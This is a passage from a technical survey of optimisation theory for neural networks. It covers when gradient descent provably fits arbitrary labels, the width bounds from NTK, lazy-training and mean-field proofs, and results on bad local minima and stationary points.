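The proof first shows that the Jacobian $J$ keeps full rank near the starting parameters. If $J$ is $L$-Lipschitz in spectral norm, it changes by at most $\alpha/2$ within a distance $\alpha/(2L)$ of the start. A change of spectral norm $\delta$ lowers the smallest singular value of $J$ by at most $\delta$, so if that value is at least $\alpha$ at the start, it stays at least $\alpha/2$ within this distance.

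While the parameters stay in this region, the error shrinks at a steady rate. The chain rule gives $de/dt=J\,d\theta/dt=-JJ^{\top}e$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert e\rVert^2=-2\lVert J^{\top}e\rVert^2\le-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\lVert e\rVert^2,$$

and hence $\lVert e(t)\rVert^2\le\lVert r\rVert^2e^{-\alpha^2t/2}$.

It remains to show that the parameters never leave the region. They move at speed $\lVert J^{\top}e\rVert$, which is at least $(\alpha/2)\lVert e\rVert$, and so

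$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert e\rVert=-\frac{\lVert J^{\top}e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert}\le-\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert J^{\top}e\rVert.$$

Every unit of distance travelled thus reduces the error by at least $\alpha/2$. The error can fall by at most $\lVert r\rVert$, so the path is no longer than $2\lVert r\rVert/\alpha$. This bound is at most the radius $\alpha/(2L)$ exactly when $4L\lVert r\rVert\le\alpha^2$.

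Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, state this guarantee as a theorem. They also bound the distance between the trained parameters and those of the linearised model, in which $J$ stays at its starting value. For gradient descent with finite steps, the argument also requires a step size that is small compared with the inverse square of the Jacobian's largest singular value.

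The condition depends on the labels only through the length of $r$, so the guarantee covers every labelling within a certain distance of the network's initial outputs.

A network with two parameters and one example shows how much stricter than necessary the condition is. The network has one linear neuron, and its output on the input 1 is $vw$. The Jacobian is $(w,v)$, so $L=1$. Starting from $v=w=1$, the output is 1 and $\alpha^2=2$, so the guarantee covers labels between 0.5 and 1.5. Gradient flow from this start fits every positive label. It fails for a label of $-1$, even though $v=1$, $w=-1$ would fit exactly. By symmetry $v$ and $w$ stay equal, so the output $v^2$ cannot be negative, and training converges to $v=w=0$, where the Jacobian is zero.

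### Why the guarantee fails near the barrier

Below the representability barrier $\alpha=0$, so the condition fails unless the initial error is already zero, and no better proof could help.

At $P=nK$ the Jacobian is square. It usually has an inverse, but $\alpha$ nearly vanishes. A random matrix illustrates how $\alpha$ recovers as the network grows. Replace the Jacobian by an $nK\times P$ matrix whose entries are independent and normally distributed, with variance $1/P$. When the matrix is large, the eigenvalues of $JJ^{\top}$ lie between approximately

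$$\left(1-\sqrt{nK/P}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\left(1+\sqrt{nK/P}\right)^2.$$

If the matrix is square, the smallest eigenvalue is typically of order $1/(nK)^2$, or about one millionth in the running example. The table gives values for larger networks. Its last column assumes that $J$ stays fixed and that the step size is the inverse of the largest eigenvalue.

| $P/(nK)$ | Width in the running example | Smallest eigenvalue | Steps to cut the slowest part of the error 1,000-fold |
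|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50 | 0.002 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 91 | 0.086 | 230 |
| 4 | 182 | 0.25 | 59 |
| 10 | 455 | 0.47 | 22 |

At width 46, the smallest that passes the parameter count for smooth activations, the last figure would be nearly 800,000.

The guarantee allows an initial error of at most $\alpha^2/(4L)$, which is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue. For a fixed $L$, going from ten parameters per label to 1.1 reduces the allowed error by a factor of more than 200. Just above the barrier, the error may therefore not reach zero before the weights leave the region where the Jacobian is guaranteed to have full rank. Training may still succeed, but it can also reach a stationary point where the Jacobian no longer has full rank.

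The Jacobian of an actual two-layer network does not have independent entries, because all the entries for one neuron and one input share the factor $\psi'(w_j\cdot x_i)$. Montanari and Zhong simulated the linearised model with ReLU and random inputs of 20 coordinates, the same number as in the running example. The smallest eigenvalue became positive almost as soon as the number of hidden weights $md$ exceeded $n$, and the training error vanished at the same point. The Jacobian can therefore have full rank close to the barrier, but it is difficult to prove that it keeps full rank during training.

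### From $n^6$ neurons to $n^2/d$

Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient descent fits any labels with a two-layer ReLU network whose width is of order $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network. If $\lambda_0$ is a constant, this width is about $10^{18}$ neurons for the running example, ignoring constant factors.

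The sixth power comes from how the proof bounds changes in the kernel. A ReLU network's Jacobian jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off at a training input, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Du and colleagues instead bounded how far each neuron's weights move. If no neuron moves farther than $R$, each of the $n^2$ entries of the kernel changes by an amount of order $R$ on average. The sizes of these changes add up to order $n^2R$, so the smallest eigenvalue stays positive if $n^2R$ is small compared with $\lambda_0$. Each neuron's weights move by at most about $n/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$ during training. Requiring this to be less than $\lambda_0/n^2$ gives $m\ge n^6/\lambda_0^4$. Adding the sizes of the changes gives a loose bound, because changes of opposite sign partly cancel in their effect on the eigenvalues.

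Early proofs for deep networks also required very large networks. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites a 2019 result by Cao and Gu that requires a width of order $n^7$. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) reports that another proof requires more than $n^{60}$ parameters.

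Zhao Song and Xin Yang reduced the width required for two-layer ReLU networks in 2019. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, reduced it further and proved a much better bound for smooth activations, which holds when $\sqrt{md}$ exceeds a constant times $n$. This was the first such result to compare the number of examples with the number of parameters instead of neurons.

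Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, restated the ReLU results in a common setting and improved on them. In his proof, he counts how often neurons switch on or off at training inputs. The condition $m>n^4/d^4$ limits the total number of switches, and $m>n$ prevents too many of them from occurring at a few inputs.

The table lists these requirements for random inputs on a sphere when training changes only the hidden weights. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

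| Proof | Activation | Width needed | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | $n^6$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Song and Yang | ReLU | $n^4/d^2$ | 2.5 billion |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | $n^4/d^3$ | 125 million |
| Razborov | ReLU | The larger of $n$ and $n^4/d^4$ | 6.25 million |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Smooth | $n^2/d$ | 50,000 |

The figures for the running example only show how the formulas scale. For random inputs, for instance, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi assume that $n$ is at most a constant times $d^2$. Here $d^2$ is 400, but they do not give the constant.

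The bound for smooth activations follows from the condition $4L\lVert r\rVert\le\alpha^2$. Bartlett and colleagues work this out for the network

$$f(x)=\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m\pm\psi(w_j\cdot x),$$

where half of the signs are positive, training changes only the hidden weights, and $s$ sets the scale of the output. The inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, and $n$ is at least $d$. With high probability, and up to constants, $\alpha$ is at least $s\sqrt d$ and $L$ is at most $s\sqrt{dn/m}$. The Lipschitz constant falls with the width because each neuron's contribution carries a factor $1/\sqrt m$. For ordinary labels and $s=1$, the initial error has length about $\sqrt n$. The condition then becomes

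$$\sqrt{\frac{dn}{m}}\,\sqrt n\lesssim d,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\sqrt{md}\gtrsim n.$$

Having $md$ slightly above $n$ already gives the Jacobian full rank. The extra factor of $n$ keeps the Jacobian almost unchanged until training ends.

In the running example, the network has 50,000 neurons and a million hidden weights to fit 1,000 labels. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi start every hidden weight from a standard normal distribution, so the starting weight vector has length about 1,000. They prove that training moves the weights a distance of order $\sqrt n$, which is about 32, or 3% of that length. Reducing the error to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its starting size takes of order $(n/d)\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps.

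They cover every labelling of the given inputs, and their own experiments succeeded with far smaller networks. They hoped to close the remaining gap, a factor of $n$. Razborov reports a loose conjecture among several researchers that gradient descent converges for networks almost as small as $md\approx n$.

### Lazy training

Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach pointed out in 2019 that a change of scale can produce the same guarantee without a wide network. Suppose the network's initial outputs on the training set are all zero, and multiply its output by $s$. This multiplies both $\alpha$ and $L$ by $s$. The initial error is still just the labels with their signs reversed, so its length stays at $\lVert y\rVert$. The condition becomes

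$$4sL\lVert y\rVert\le s^2\alpha^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s\ge\frac{4L\lVert y\rVert}{\alpha^2}.$$

If the Jacobian has full rank at the start of training and a finite Lipschitz constant, then for any given labels there is an output scale $s$ large enough for gradient descent to fit them. With a larger scale, a smaller movement of the weights produces the same change in the output. Chizat and colleagues called this kind of training lazy because the weights barely move.

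The initial output must be zero or close to it, because otherwise scaling also magnifies the initial error. A mirrored start makes the output zero by giving each hidden neuron a twin with the same hidden weights and the opposite output weight, so that their outputs cancel. Training then moves the twins in opposite directions, and their outputs no longer cancel.

For random inputs, Bartlett and colleagues show that scaling reduces the requirement to $md\ge Cn\log n$ for some constant $C$, provided $s$ is at least of order $n/\sqrt{md}$. With $s=10$, the condition on $s$ would allow about 500 neurons in the running example instead of 50,000, again ignoring constants. Their theorem assumes an activation with bounded first and second derivatives and labels drawn from a light-tailed distribution. But the bounds on the Jacobian do not involve the labels, so the argument also applies to any labels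 of comparable size.

Combining the scaling argument with the rank theorem of Madden and Thrampoulidis gives a guarantee with fewer neurons. In a mirrored network of width $m$, twin neurons contribute the same columns to the Jacobian with opposite signs, so only half the neurons count towards its rank. With tanh, the Jacobian therefore has rank $n$ for almost all inputs and starting weights when $(m/2)d\ge n$. The running example needs 100 neurons, or 2.2 parameters per label. Gradient flow on this network reaches zero error for any real labels on typical inputs if the output scale is large enough.

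But this network may train extremely slowly. The rank of its kernel depends on a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix from 50 distinct neurons. If that matrix behaved like a square Gaussian one, the kernel's largest eigenvalue would be millions of times its smallest, and gradient descent would need tens of millions of steps to cut the slowest-shrinking part of the error 1,000-fold. Raising $s$ does not reduce the number of steps. It speeds up the flow by a factor of $s^2$, but the step size must shrink by the same factor to keep gradient descent stable. Doubling the width to 200 makes the matrix twice as wide as it is tall, and the same Gaussian comparison gives about 230 steps.

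Real kernels are less favourable than this Gaussian model because random inputs usually produce some large eigenvalues as well, which is why Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's step count grows like $n/d$.

The required scale $s$ also depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha^2$ is a million times smaller, $s$ must be a million times larger for the same $L$ and labels. A network with such a large scale is a poor model of ordinary training, where the weights may move a long way. Razborov reports that critics consider the whole lazy regime irrelevant to practice because the network learns essentially no useful features. He defends it as a simple case for developing the mathematics, since there are few proofs of convergence for regression outside it.

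Reducing the scale has the opposite effect. If $s$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, as in the network Montanari and Urbani studied, the condition $\sqrt{md}\gtrsim n/s$ becomes $\sqrt d\gtrsim n$, which doesn't depend on the width, so adding neurons no longer helps to meet it. Bartlett and colleagues show that the hidden weights then move by at least a fraction of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ of their initial length, however wide the network is. In the running example, this fraction is about 0.14, ignoring the constant factor.

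Proofs for this scale, known as the mean-field regime, treat infinitely many neurons as a continuous distribution. If the activation is analytic and the neurons' weights still fill some open region, a distribution at which training of both layers stops must minimise the loss. This argument avoids the lazy assumption but does not give a finite width in terms of $n$.

### Guarantees with about one parameter per label

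Montanari and Zhong prove that the linearised two-layer model fits every real labelling with high probability when

$$md\ge n(\log md)^C$$

for some constant $C$. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and $n$ lies between a constant times $d$ and a fixed power of $d$, apart from ranges close to $d^2$, $d^3$ and so on. The activation can be almost anything except a low-degree polynomial, and ReLU qualifies. Once the Jacobian has full rank, fitting the linearised model means solving $n$ linear equations, and gradient descent can do that for any labels.

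They prove that the tangent kernel has full rank by comparing it with the kernel of an infinitely wide network. The infinite-width kernel is close to the sum of a kernel built from low-degree polynomials and a positive multiple of the identity matrix. The identity term appears because the space of high-degree polynomials has many more dimensions than there are inputs. In those dimensions, the features of different inputs are nearly at right angles, so the network can fit each input's label almost independently of the others.

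With ReLU and a kernel scaled so that its diagonal entries are close to one half, the smallest eigenvalue tends to one quarter when $n$ is well below $d^2$. When $n$ is well above $d^2$ and well below $d^3$, which is loosely true of the running example, the limit is about 0.09. These are limits for large $n$ and $d$, but they show that the eigenvalue does not have to shrink to zero as the data set grows.

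For the actual network, the theorem still requires either a large output scale or about $n^2$ hidden weights. Montanari and Zhong expect that the quadratic requirement at the ordinary scale comes from the proof and that later work will lower it.

Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, extended the near-linear bound to deep networks, whose layers can have as few as about $\sqrt n$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the activation is smooth and that each layer is at most a constant factor wider than the one before. They also assume that the inputs come from a distribution on which smooth functions rarely take values far from their average. Examples include normal distributions and the distributions of images produced by some generative networks.

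Bombari and colleagues bound the smallest eigenvalue using only the weights between the last two hidden layers. Such a network can therefore fit any real labels on random inputs to any accuracy. They also prove that gradient descent converges to zero loss for labels of ordinary size. For this proof, they use a mirrored start and multiply the variance of the output weights by $d^3n^2$. With $d=20$ and $n=1{,}000$, the output weights start at about 90,000 times their usual size. If all layers are about as wide as the input, the number of steps grows like $n\log(1/\epsilon)$.

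The logarithmic factor can also be large. The proof requires the number of weights between the last two hidden layers to grow faster than $n(\log n)^8$. With natural logarithms and no constant factor, this expression is about 5 billion for 1,000 examples, while $n^2$ is 1 million. Under the same assumptions, it drops below $n^2$ only beyond about 200 billion examples. The theorem establishes how the required number of weights scales with $n$, but it does not show that a small network is enough for datasets of realistic size.

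Amit Daniely obtained near-linear results for random inputs with random class labels, not for all labellings. According to Montanari and Zhong, his first result guarantees fitting all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples in polynomial time when $md\ge Cn/\varepsilon^2$. If 10% of the labels may be wrong, the bound requires $md\ge 100Cn$. To guarantee that all of 1,000 labels are right, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.001, so the bound would require $md$ to be more than a million times $Cn$.

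Daniely then showed that gradient descent can fit every label without errors when the inputs have normally distributed coordinates. If $md\ge Cn(\log d)^4$, a single gradient step from a suitable starting point is enough. One step can be enough because each output only needs the right sign, so this result does not carry over to real-valued labels.

### Training only the output layer

Kawaguchi and Huang claim that gradient descent can train deep networks whose number of parameters grows only linearly with $n$, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers all labels between $-1$ and 1 and any convex loss with a Lipschitz gradient. It requires distinct inputs of length 1 and an increasing, analytic activation such as the sigmoid or a smoothed ReLU.

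The proof gives each parameter its own learning rate and sets the rate to zero in every layer except the last. The hidden layers stay at their random starting values, so training the output weights and biases is linear regression when the loss is squared. The proof therefore requires at least $n$ neurons in the last hidden layer.

Kawaguchi and Huang use a layer of $n$ neurons but keep the parameter count low by making the layer just before it very narrow, with a width that grows only like $\log n$. Each of the $n$ neurons then has only about $\log n$ input weights, and the total is roughly $n(K+\log n)$, plus terms that depend on the depth and on $d$. Without that narrow layer, each neuron receives all $d$ coordinates, so their bound for two-layer networks is of order $n(d+K)$. In the running example, this means about 1,000 neurons and 22,000 parameters, the same size as the simplest construction,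 which uses one neuron per example.

The theorem also guarantees only that some architecture with the given number of parameters is trainable with suitable learning rates. A network with the same number of parameters but narrower hidden layers may not satisfy the proof's conditions.

The proof also does not show that training is fast. Like the rank theorem of Madden and Thrampoulidis, it uses a property of analytic functions to show that the matrix of hidden values has rank $n$ for almost all starting weights. This argument gives no lower bound on the matrix's smallest singular value. After $t$ steps, the loss is within a constant times $D^2/t$ of its minimum, where $D$ is the distance from the starting output weights to the nearest exact solution. If the matrix is nearly singular, $D$ can be very large, which makes this bound weak. In short, Kawaguchi and Huang prove that linear regression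 on enough random features converges, but they do not show how training the hidden layers could reduce the number of neurons needed to below $n$.

Razborov proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks in which both layers are trained. The inputs are random, an adversary may choose the labels, and both step sizes are small. If the output layer's learning rate is more than about $1+n/d$ times the hidden layer's, a width slightly above $n$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example, the output layer would have to learn more than 50 times as fast. With equal rates, the required width is again the larger of $n$ and $n^4/d^4$. Fast output weights can fit the labels before the hidden neurons have changed much, so this result, too, needs about one neuron per example.

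Some newer proofs work for much smaller networks because they restrict the labels. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a ReLU network with two hidden neurons can learn a linear function from a number of random inputs proportional to $d$. Two neurons can represent such a function exactly, because $a\cdot x=\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a\cdot x)$. In the running example, that network would have 44 parameters for 1,000 labels. This is consistent with the representability barrier, because labellings that follow a linear function have zero volume among all labellings.

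Zeng and Gu (2025), in *Optimization and generalization analysis for two-layer physics-informed neural networks without over-parametrization*, likewise make assumptions about the target. They study networks trained by stochastic gradient descent to satisfy equations from physics. The required width depends on the problem and the desired accuracy $\varepsilon$, but not on the number of training samples. They guarantee a training loss of order $\varepsilon$ rather than an exact fit.

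## Bad stationary points and worst-case hardness

The convergence proofs above follow training from start to finish. A less demanding approach is to study only the points where gradient descent could settle, which must be stationary points. If every stationary point in some part of parameter space has zero error, any training run that settles there has memorised the labels.

### The full-rank criterion

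The gradient of the squared loss is $J^{\top}e$, where $e$ is the vector of errors, so

$$J^{\top}e=0\ \text{ and }\ \operatorname{rank}J=nK\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e=0.$$

If the $nK$ rows of $J$ are linearly independent, a linear combination of them is zero only when every coefficient is zero. A stationary point with positive error must therefore have a Jacobian of rank less than $nK$. The same is true of the matrix formed from any subset of the columns, such as those for the hidden weights, because the gradient with respect to those parameters is also zero.

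Below the representability barrier, every Jacobian is rank-deficient, so the criterion never applies. Above the barrier, a bad stationary point requires a rank-deficient Jacobian, but rank deficiency alone is not enough, because the error vector must also be orthogonal to every column of $J$. In the earlier example of two ReLU neurons stuck on the labels 2, 3, 1, the errors are $0.5,-1,0.5$. The entries of each column of that Jacobian lie on a straight line when plotted against the inputs, and the error vector is orthogonal to every such column.

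Extra width does not eliminate stationary points with positive error. A 10-neuron network is too small to fit typical labels in the running example, so its stationary points have positive error. Splitting one neuron into two copies with the same hidden weights, and dividing its output weight between them, leaves the network's output unchanged. The new columns of the Jacobian are multiples of old ones, so the error vector remains orthogonal to all of them and the larger network is also at a stationary point. Repeating this until the network has 100 neurons gives a stationary point with the same error, where the Jacobian has 2,200 columns but rank at most 220.

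Some of these points are saddle points, where the loss decreases in at least one direction. Gradient descent from a random start usually escapes a saddle with downward curvature, but it cannot escape a local minimum. A local minimum is bad if its loss exceeds the lowest loss the network can reach.

### A region without bad stationary points

Zhang and colleagues (2021) look for a region of parameter space where the criterion always applies. Their network has a smooth activation such as tanh and an even number of hidden neurons, at least $2n/d$ (100 in the running example). Training begins from a mirrored start, where paired neurons cancel so that every output is zero.

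At this starting point $W_0$, the Jacobian with respect to the hidden weights $W$ almost always has rank $n$, and it keeps that rank while $W$ stays within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of $W_0$. Every stationary point in this ball therefore has zero error, provided no output weight is zero. The ball also contains the hidden weights of the perfect fit from the paper's existence proof, although the output weights of that fit may be large.

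Ordinary training may leave the ball. Simply confining the hidden weights to it can create new places to get stuck, where the gradient pushes the weights outwards and the constraint holds them back. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by also tying the output weights together in pairs. They minimise the loss of

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m/2}v_j\big(\psi(w_j\cdot x)-\psi(w_{j+m/2}\cdot x)\big)$$

subject to $\lVert W-W_0\rVert\le\varepsilon$, $v_j\ge\zeta$ and $v_j\le\kappa v_k$ for all $j$ and $k$, where $\zeta$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. They prove that every KKT point of this problem has loss of order $\varepsilon^2$. A KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) is the constrained version of a stationary point: no small move that respects the constraints reduces the loss to first order.

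The proof compares two ways of enlarging the outputs. At a KKT point on the surface of the ball, the loss would fall fastest if $W$ moved directly away from $W_0$. The output is zero at $W_0$ and nearly linear in $W$ nearby, so moving $W$ 1% further from $W_0$ raises every output by about 1%. Raising all the output weights by 1% has the same effect. The constraints allow that change, so at a KKT point it cannot reduce the loss. The outward move can therefore reduce the loss only through the network's curvature, which limits the gradient to order $\varepsilon$. Because the Jacobian has full rank, the loss is then at most of order $\varepsilon^2$.

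If we keep track of the size of the error in this argument, we get a stronger conclusion. Let $\sigma$ be a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the Jacobian in the ball when all output weights have size 1, let $C$ bound the curvature, and let $v_{\min}$ be the smallest output weight. At a KKT point on the surface,

$$\sigma\,v_{\min}\lVert e\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\nabla_WL\rVert\;\le\;C\kappa\,v_{\min}\,\varepsilon\lVert e\rVert.$$

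If $\varepsilon<\sigma/(C\kappa)$, both inequalities can hold only when $e=0$. In a small enough ball, every KKT point therefore fits the labels exactly.

Zhang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the hidden weights back to the nearest point of the ball. They expect this algorithm to converge to a KKT point under mild technical conditions, but leave the proof to later work. The permitted radius is proportional to the smallest singular value of the starting Jacobian, which can be tiny at width $2n/d$, and the output weights may then have to grow very large. The convergence condition from the previous section covers gradient flow on a mirrored network of this width, but only with a large output scale fixed in advance.

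### Bad local minima at every width

Outside such a region, bad local minima can exist however wide the network is. Take $m$ exponential neurons without biases, the inputs $-2$, $0$ and $2$, and the labels 1, 4 and 1. If every hidden weight is zero and every output weight is $2/m$, the network outputs 2 everywhere and the loss is 3. All nearby networks also have positive output weights, so their output is a convex function of $x$, and its value at 0 is at most the average of its values at $-2$ and $2$. No outputs with this property are closer to the labels than $2,2,2$, so no nearby network has a lower loss. Yet three exponential neurons with different hidden weights and output weights of both signs can fit the labels exactly.

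*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) proves that bad local minima exist for a broad class of smooth activations. The activation only needs a point where its value, slope and curvature are all nonzero, and sigmoid and tanh both have one. For any typical set of more than $d^2/2+3d/2$ inputs (more than 230 in the running example), some labels produce a bad local minimum at every width from two upwards. This refuted a classical claim that sigmoid networks with at least $n$ neurons have no bad local minima.

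The labels in that theorem depend on the inputs and have zero volume among all labellings. Ding and colleagues also prove that the labels that produce bad local minima have positive volume for sigmoid networks with one-dimensional inputs, more than five examples and at least $n$ neurons.

With ReLU, almost all labels produce local minima with positive loss. Ding and colleagues show that such a minimum exists if the activation is linear on some interval and the hidden layer is wider than $d$, unless the labels are exactly a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. Like the stuck pair of neurons, the network can sit at the best linear fit, where every neuron stays on its linear piece for all the training inputs. In the running example, that fit has 21 coefficients. If the labels are pure noise, a network stuck there leaves about 98% of the labels' squared size unexplained, whether it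 has 100 neurons or 10,000.

These theorems prove that bad minima exist, but not that training reaches them. The exponential example needs all $m$ output weights to be positive, which happens with probability $2^{-m}$ if their signs are random.

### All regions or most regions

The parameter space of a ReLU network divides into regions according to which neurons are on at which training inputs. For fixed output weights, the network's outputs at these inputs are linear in the hidden weights within each region. We can therefore ask whether all regions are free of bad local minima, or only most of them.

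Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, cover all regions at once when $md\ge n$, but they change the network. They use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a fixed nonzero slope instead of setting them to zero. They also multiply each neuron's value at each example by its own random factor, which is similar to dropout noise but stays fixed during the analysis. For almost all inputs and factors, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero error.

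Each training example $x_i$ gives one row of the Jacobian, which consists of copies of $x_i$, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's slope at $x_i$. The random factors make these slopes irregular enough for the $n$ rows to be linearly independent in every region. Without the factors, the proof would fail in a region where all neurons are on at all inputs, because the rank there is at most $d$. In the running example, 50 neurons need 50,000 random factors, and the fit holds only with those factors in place. Soudry and Carmon describe the random factors as purely a proof strategy. Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem does not establish that a zero-error solution exists.

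In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) study ordinary ReLU networks without noise. They assume typical inputs and a width of at least $n/d$ and at least a constant times $\log(n/(\epsilon d))$. They prove that, in all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of regions, each given by an on-off pattern, every differentiable stationary point where no output weight is zero has zero error. The proof uses the fact that a random square matrix of zeros and ones is almost always invertible.

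However, this count includes patterns that no network can produce. In the running example, a neuron without a bias has $2^{1000}$ conceivable on-off patterns on the inputs, but by Cover's formula only about $2^{133}$ of them can occur. The achievable patterns of $m$ neurons therefore make up about $2^{-867m}$ of the total, and the theorem's exceptions could include all of them. The problem disappears when $d\ge n$, because every pattern can then occur.

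For one-dimensional inputs and neurons with biases, Karhadkar and colleagues count only achievable patterns. Each neuron turns on to the left or right of some cut between inputs, which gives $2n$ patterns per neuron. The Jacobian has full rank if the neurons' cuts cover enough different positions. With patterns chosen at random, this takes $2n\ln(n/\epsilon)$ neurons, or about 23,000 for 1,000 inputs and $\epsilon=0.01$. This result also rules out bad local minima on the boundaries between regions. With roughly twice as many neurons, suitably divided between positive and negative output weights, most regions also contain an exact fit. In 2023, they left open the case of $d$ between 1 and $n$.

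Regions also differ greatly in size, so counting them can mislead. Karhadkar and colleagues therefore bound the probability that a network with normally distributed random weights has a full-rank Jacobian. Their condition on the inputs uses a number $\gamma$. For a randomly chosen neuron, no fixed nonzero combination of its on-off values at the inputs may vanish with probability above $1-\gamma$. A width of

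$$m\ge\frac{8}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac d\epsilon+\frac2\gamma\left(\frac nd+1\right)$$

then gives full rank with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

For fixed $\gamma$, this bound grows only like $n/d$. But if the inputs in the running example are normally distributed, the closest two typically point about 34 degrees apart, so a random neuron distinguishes them only 19% of the time. That limits $\gamma$ to about 0.19, and the bound requires over 2,000 neurons for $\epsilon=0.01$. In simulations with random inputs, Karhadkar and colleagues found that the width needed for full rank grew linearly with $n$, and more slowly for larger $d$, as the $n/d$ scaling predicts.

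### Quadratic and polynomial activations

Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, study quadratic activations. They fix the output weights, with at least $d$ positive and at least $d$ negative, and train only the hidden weights. They show that, for any data set, every local minimum is global and every saddle point has a direction of downward curvature.

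A short argument shows why the signs matter. The network computes $x^{\top}Ax$ with $A=\sum_jv_jw_jw_j^{\top}$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $A$ is $G=\sum_ie_ix_ix_i^{\top}$. At a stationary point, $Gw_j=0$ for every neuron with a nonzero output weight. If the hidden weight vectors of the positive neurons span all $d$ dimensions, then $G=0$.

If the positive neurons' weight vectors do not span the input space, they are linearly dependent. For any direction $u$, we can then choose multiples of $u$ to add to them so that the first-order changes in $A$ cancel and only a positive multiple of $uu^{\top}$ remains. This change cannot reduce the loss at a local minimum, so $u^{\top}Gu\ge0$. The same argument for the negative neurons gives either $G=0$ or $u^{\top}Gu\le0$ for every $u$. Hence $G=0$, and because the loss is convex in $A$, the minimum is global. For typical inputs with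 $n\le d(d+1)/2$, the matrices $x_ix_i^{\top}$ are linearly independent, so $G=0$ also makes every error zero.

At $d=20$, this takes 40 neurons with 800 trained weights and covers up to 210 arbitrary labels. Quadratic networks of any width cannot represent the 1,000 labels of the running example. Rong Ge, Runzhe Wang and Haoyu Zhao addressed this limit in *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) by putting a fixed random layer with a polynomial activation in front of the quadratic neurons, which supplies more coordinates. They prove that perturbed gradient descent then memorises the training data with only a constant factor more parameters than examples.

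In the running example, 45 such coordinates have 1,035 pairwise products. If these products are independent enough on the data, 90 quadratic neurons can fit any 1,000 labels with 4,050 trained weights, or about four per label. The network has two hidden layers, but training changes only the second.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues also tested softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, on 100 inputs with ten coordinates each. The labels came from a network of the same form, so they were not arbitrary. With 13 or more neurons (at least 130 hidden weights), every gradient descent run reached a global minimum.

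### Where gradient descent gets stuck

Bad minima can be hard to avoid when the network is only just large enough. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies labels from a teacher network with $k$ ReLU neurons, whose hidden weight vectors are orthogonal unit vectors. All output weights equal 1 in both the teacher and the trained network. The loss is the average over all normally distributed inputs instead of a finite training set, so the ratio of parameters to labels does not apply. Here, "extra neurons" means neurons beyond the teacher's $k$.

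Safran and Shamir prove that bad local minima exist when both networks have between 6 and 20 neurons. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point with positive loss, then used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, the curvature and the third derivatives. These bounds imply that a true local minimum lies within about two millionths of that point.

At the bad minimum found for six neurons, five of the student's neurons nearly match five of the teacher's, but each leans slightly towards the teacher's sixth. The student's sixth neuron points away from the teacher's sixth. The table shows how often 1,000 random starts ended at a verified bad minimum.

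| Teacher's neurons | Same width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | None found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | None found |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | None found |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | None found |

Two extra neurons removed the problem in these runs, but the values in the column for one extra neuron rise quickly with the size of the teacher, so larger teachers may need more than two.

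When training starts from very small weights, extra neurons may not help at all. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analyse gradient flow on ReLU and leaky ReLU networks from such a start. At first the outputs are close to zero, so the errors are approximately the labels with their signs reversed. Each neuron's weight vector then turns towards or away from a vector of the form

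$$\frac1n\sum_{i\,:\,\text{neuron on}}y_ix_i,$$

depending on the sign of its output weight. The vectors turn much faster than they grow. By the time their sizes matter, most neurons point in one of a few directions or are off at every input.

A data set of three points shows how this can prevent memorisation. Let the inputs be $-0.95$, $0$ and $0.95$, with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons can fit them exactly:

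$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.05)+\mathrm{ReLU}(0.05-x).$$

When the initial weights are small, all active neurons with positive output weights turn towards the same direction, which has a positive bias and an input weight of zero. They are then active at all three inputs and act as a single linear neuron. Training converges to the best straight-line fit, which outputs 0.7 at every input.

At that point, a positive neuron active at only one end would reduce the loss, but early alignment has left none. A negative neuron could lower the output in the middle, where the output is too high. But any ReLU neuron active in the middle is also active at one or both ends, so a negative one also lowers the output there, by enough to cancel the benefit.

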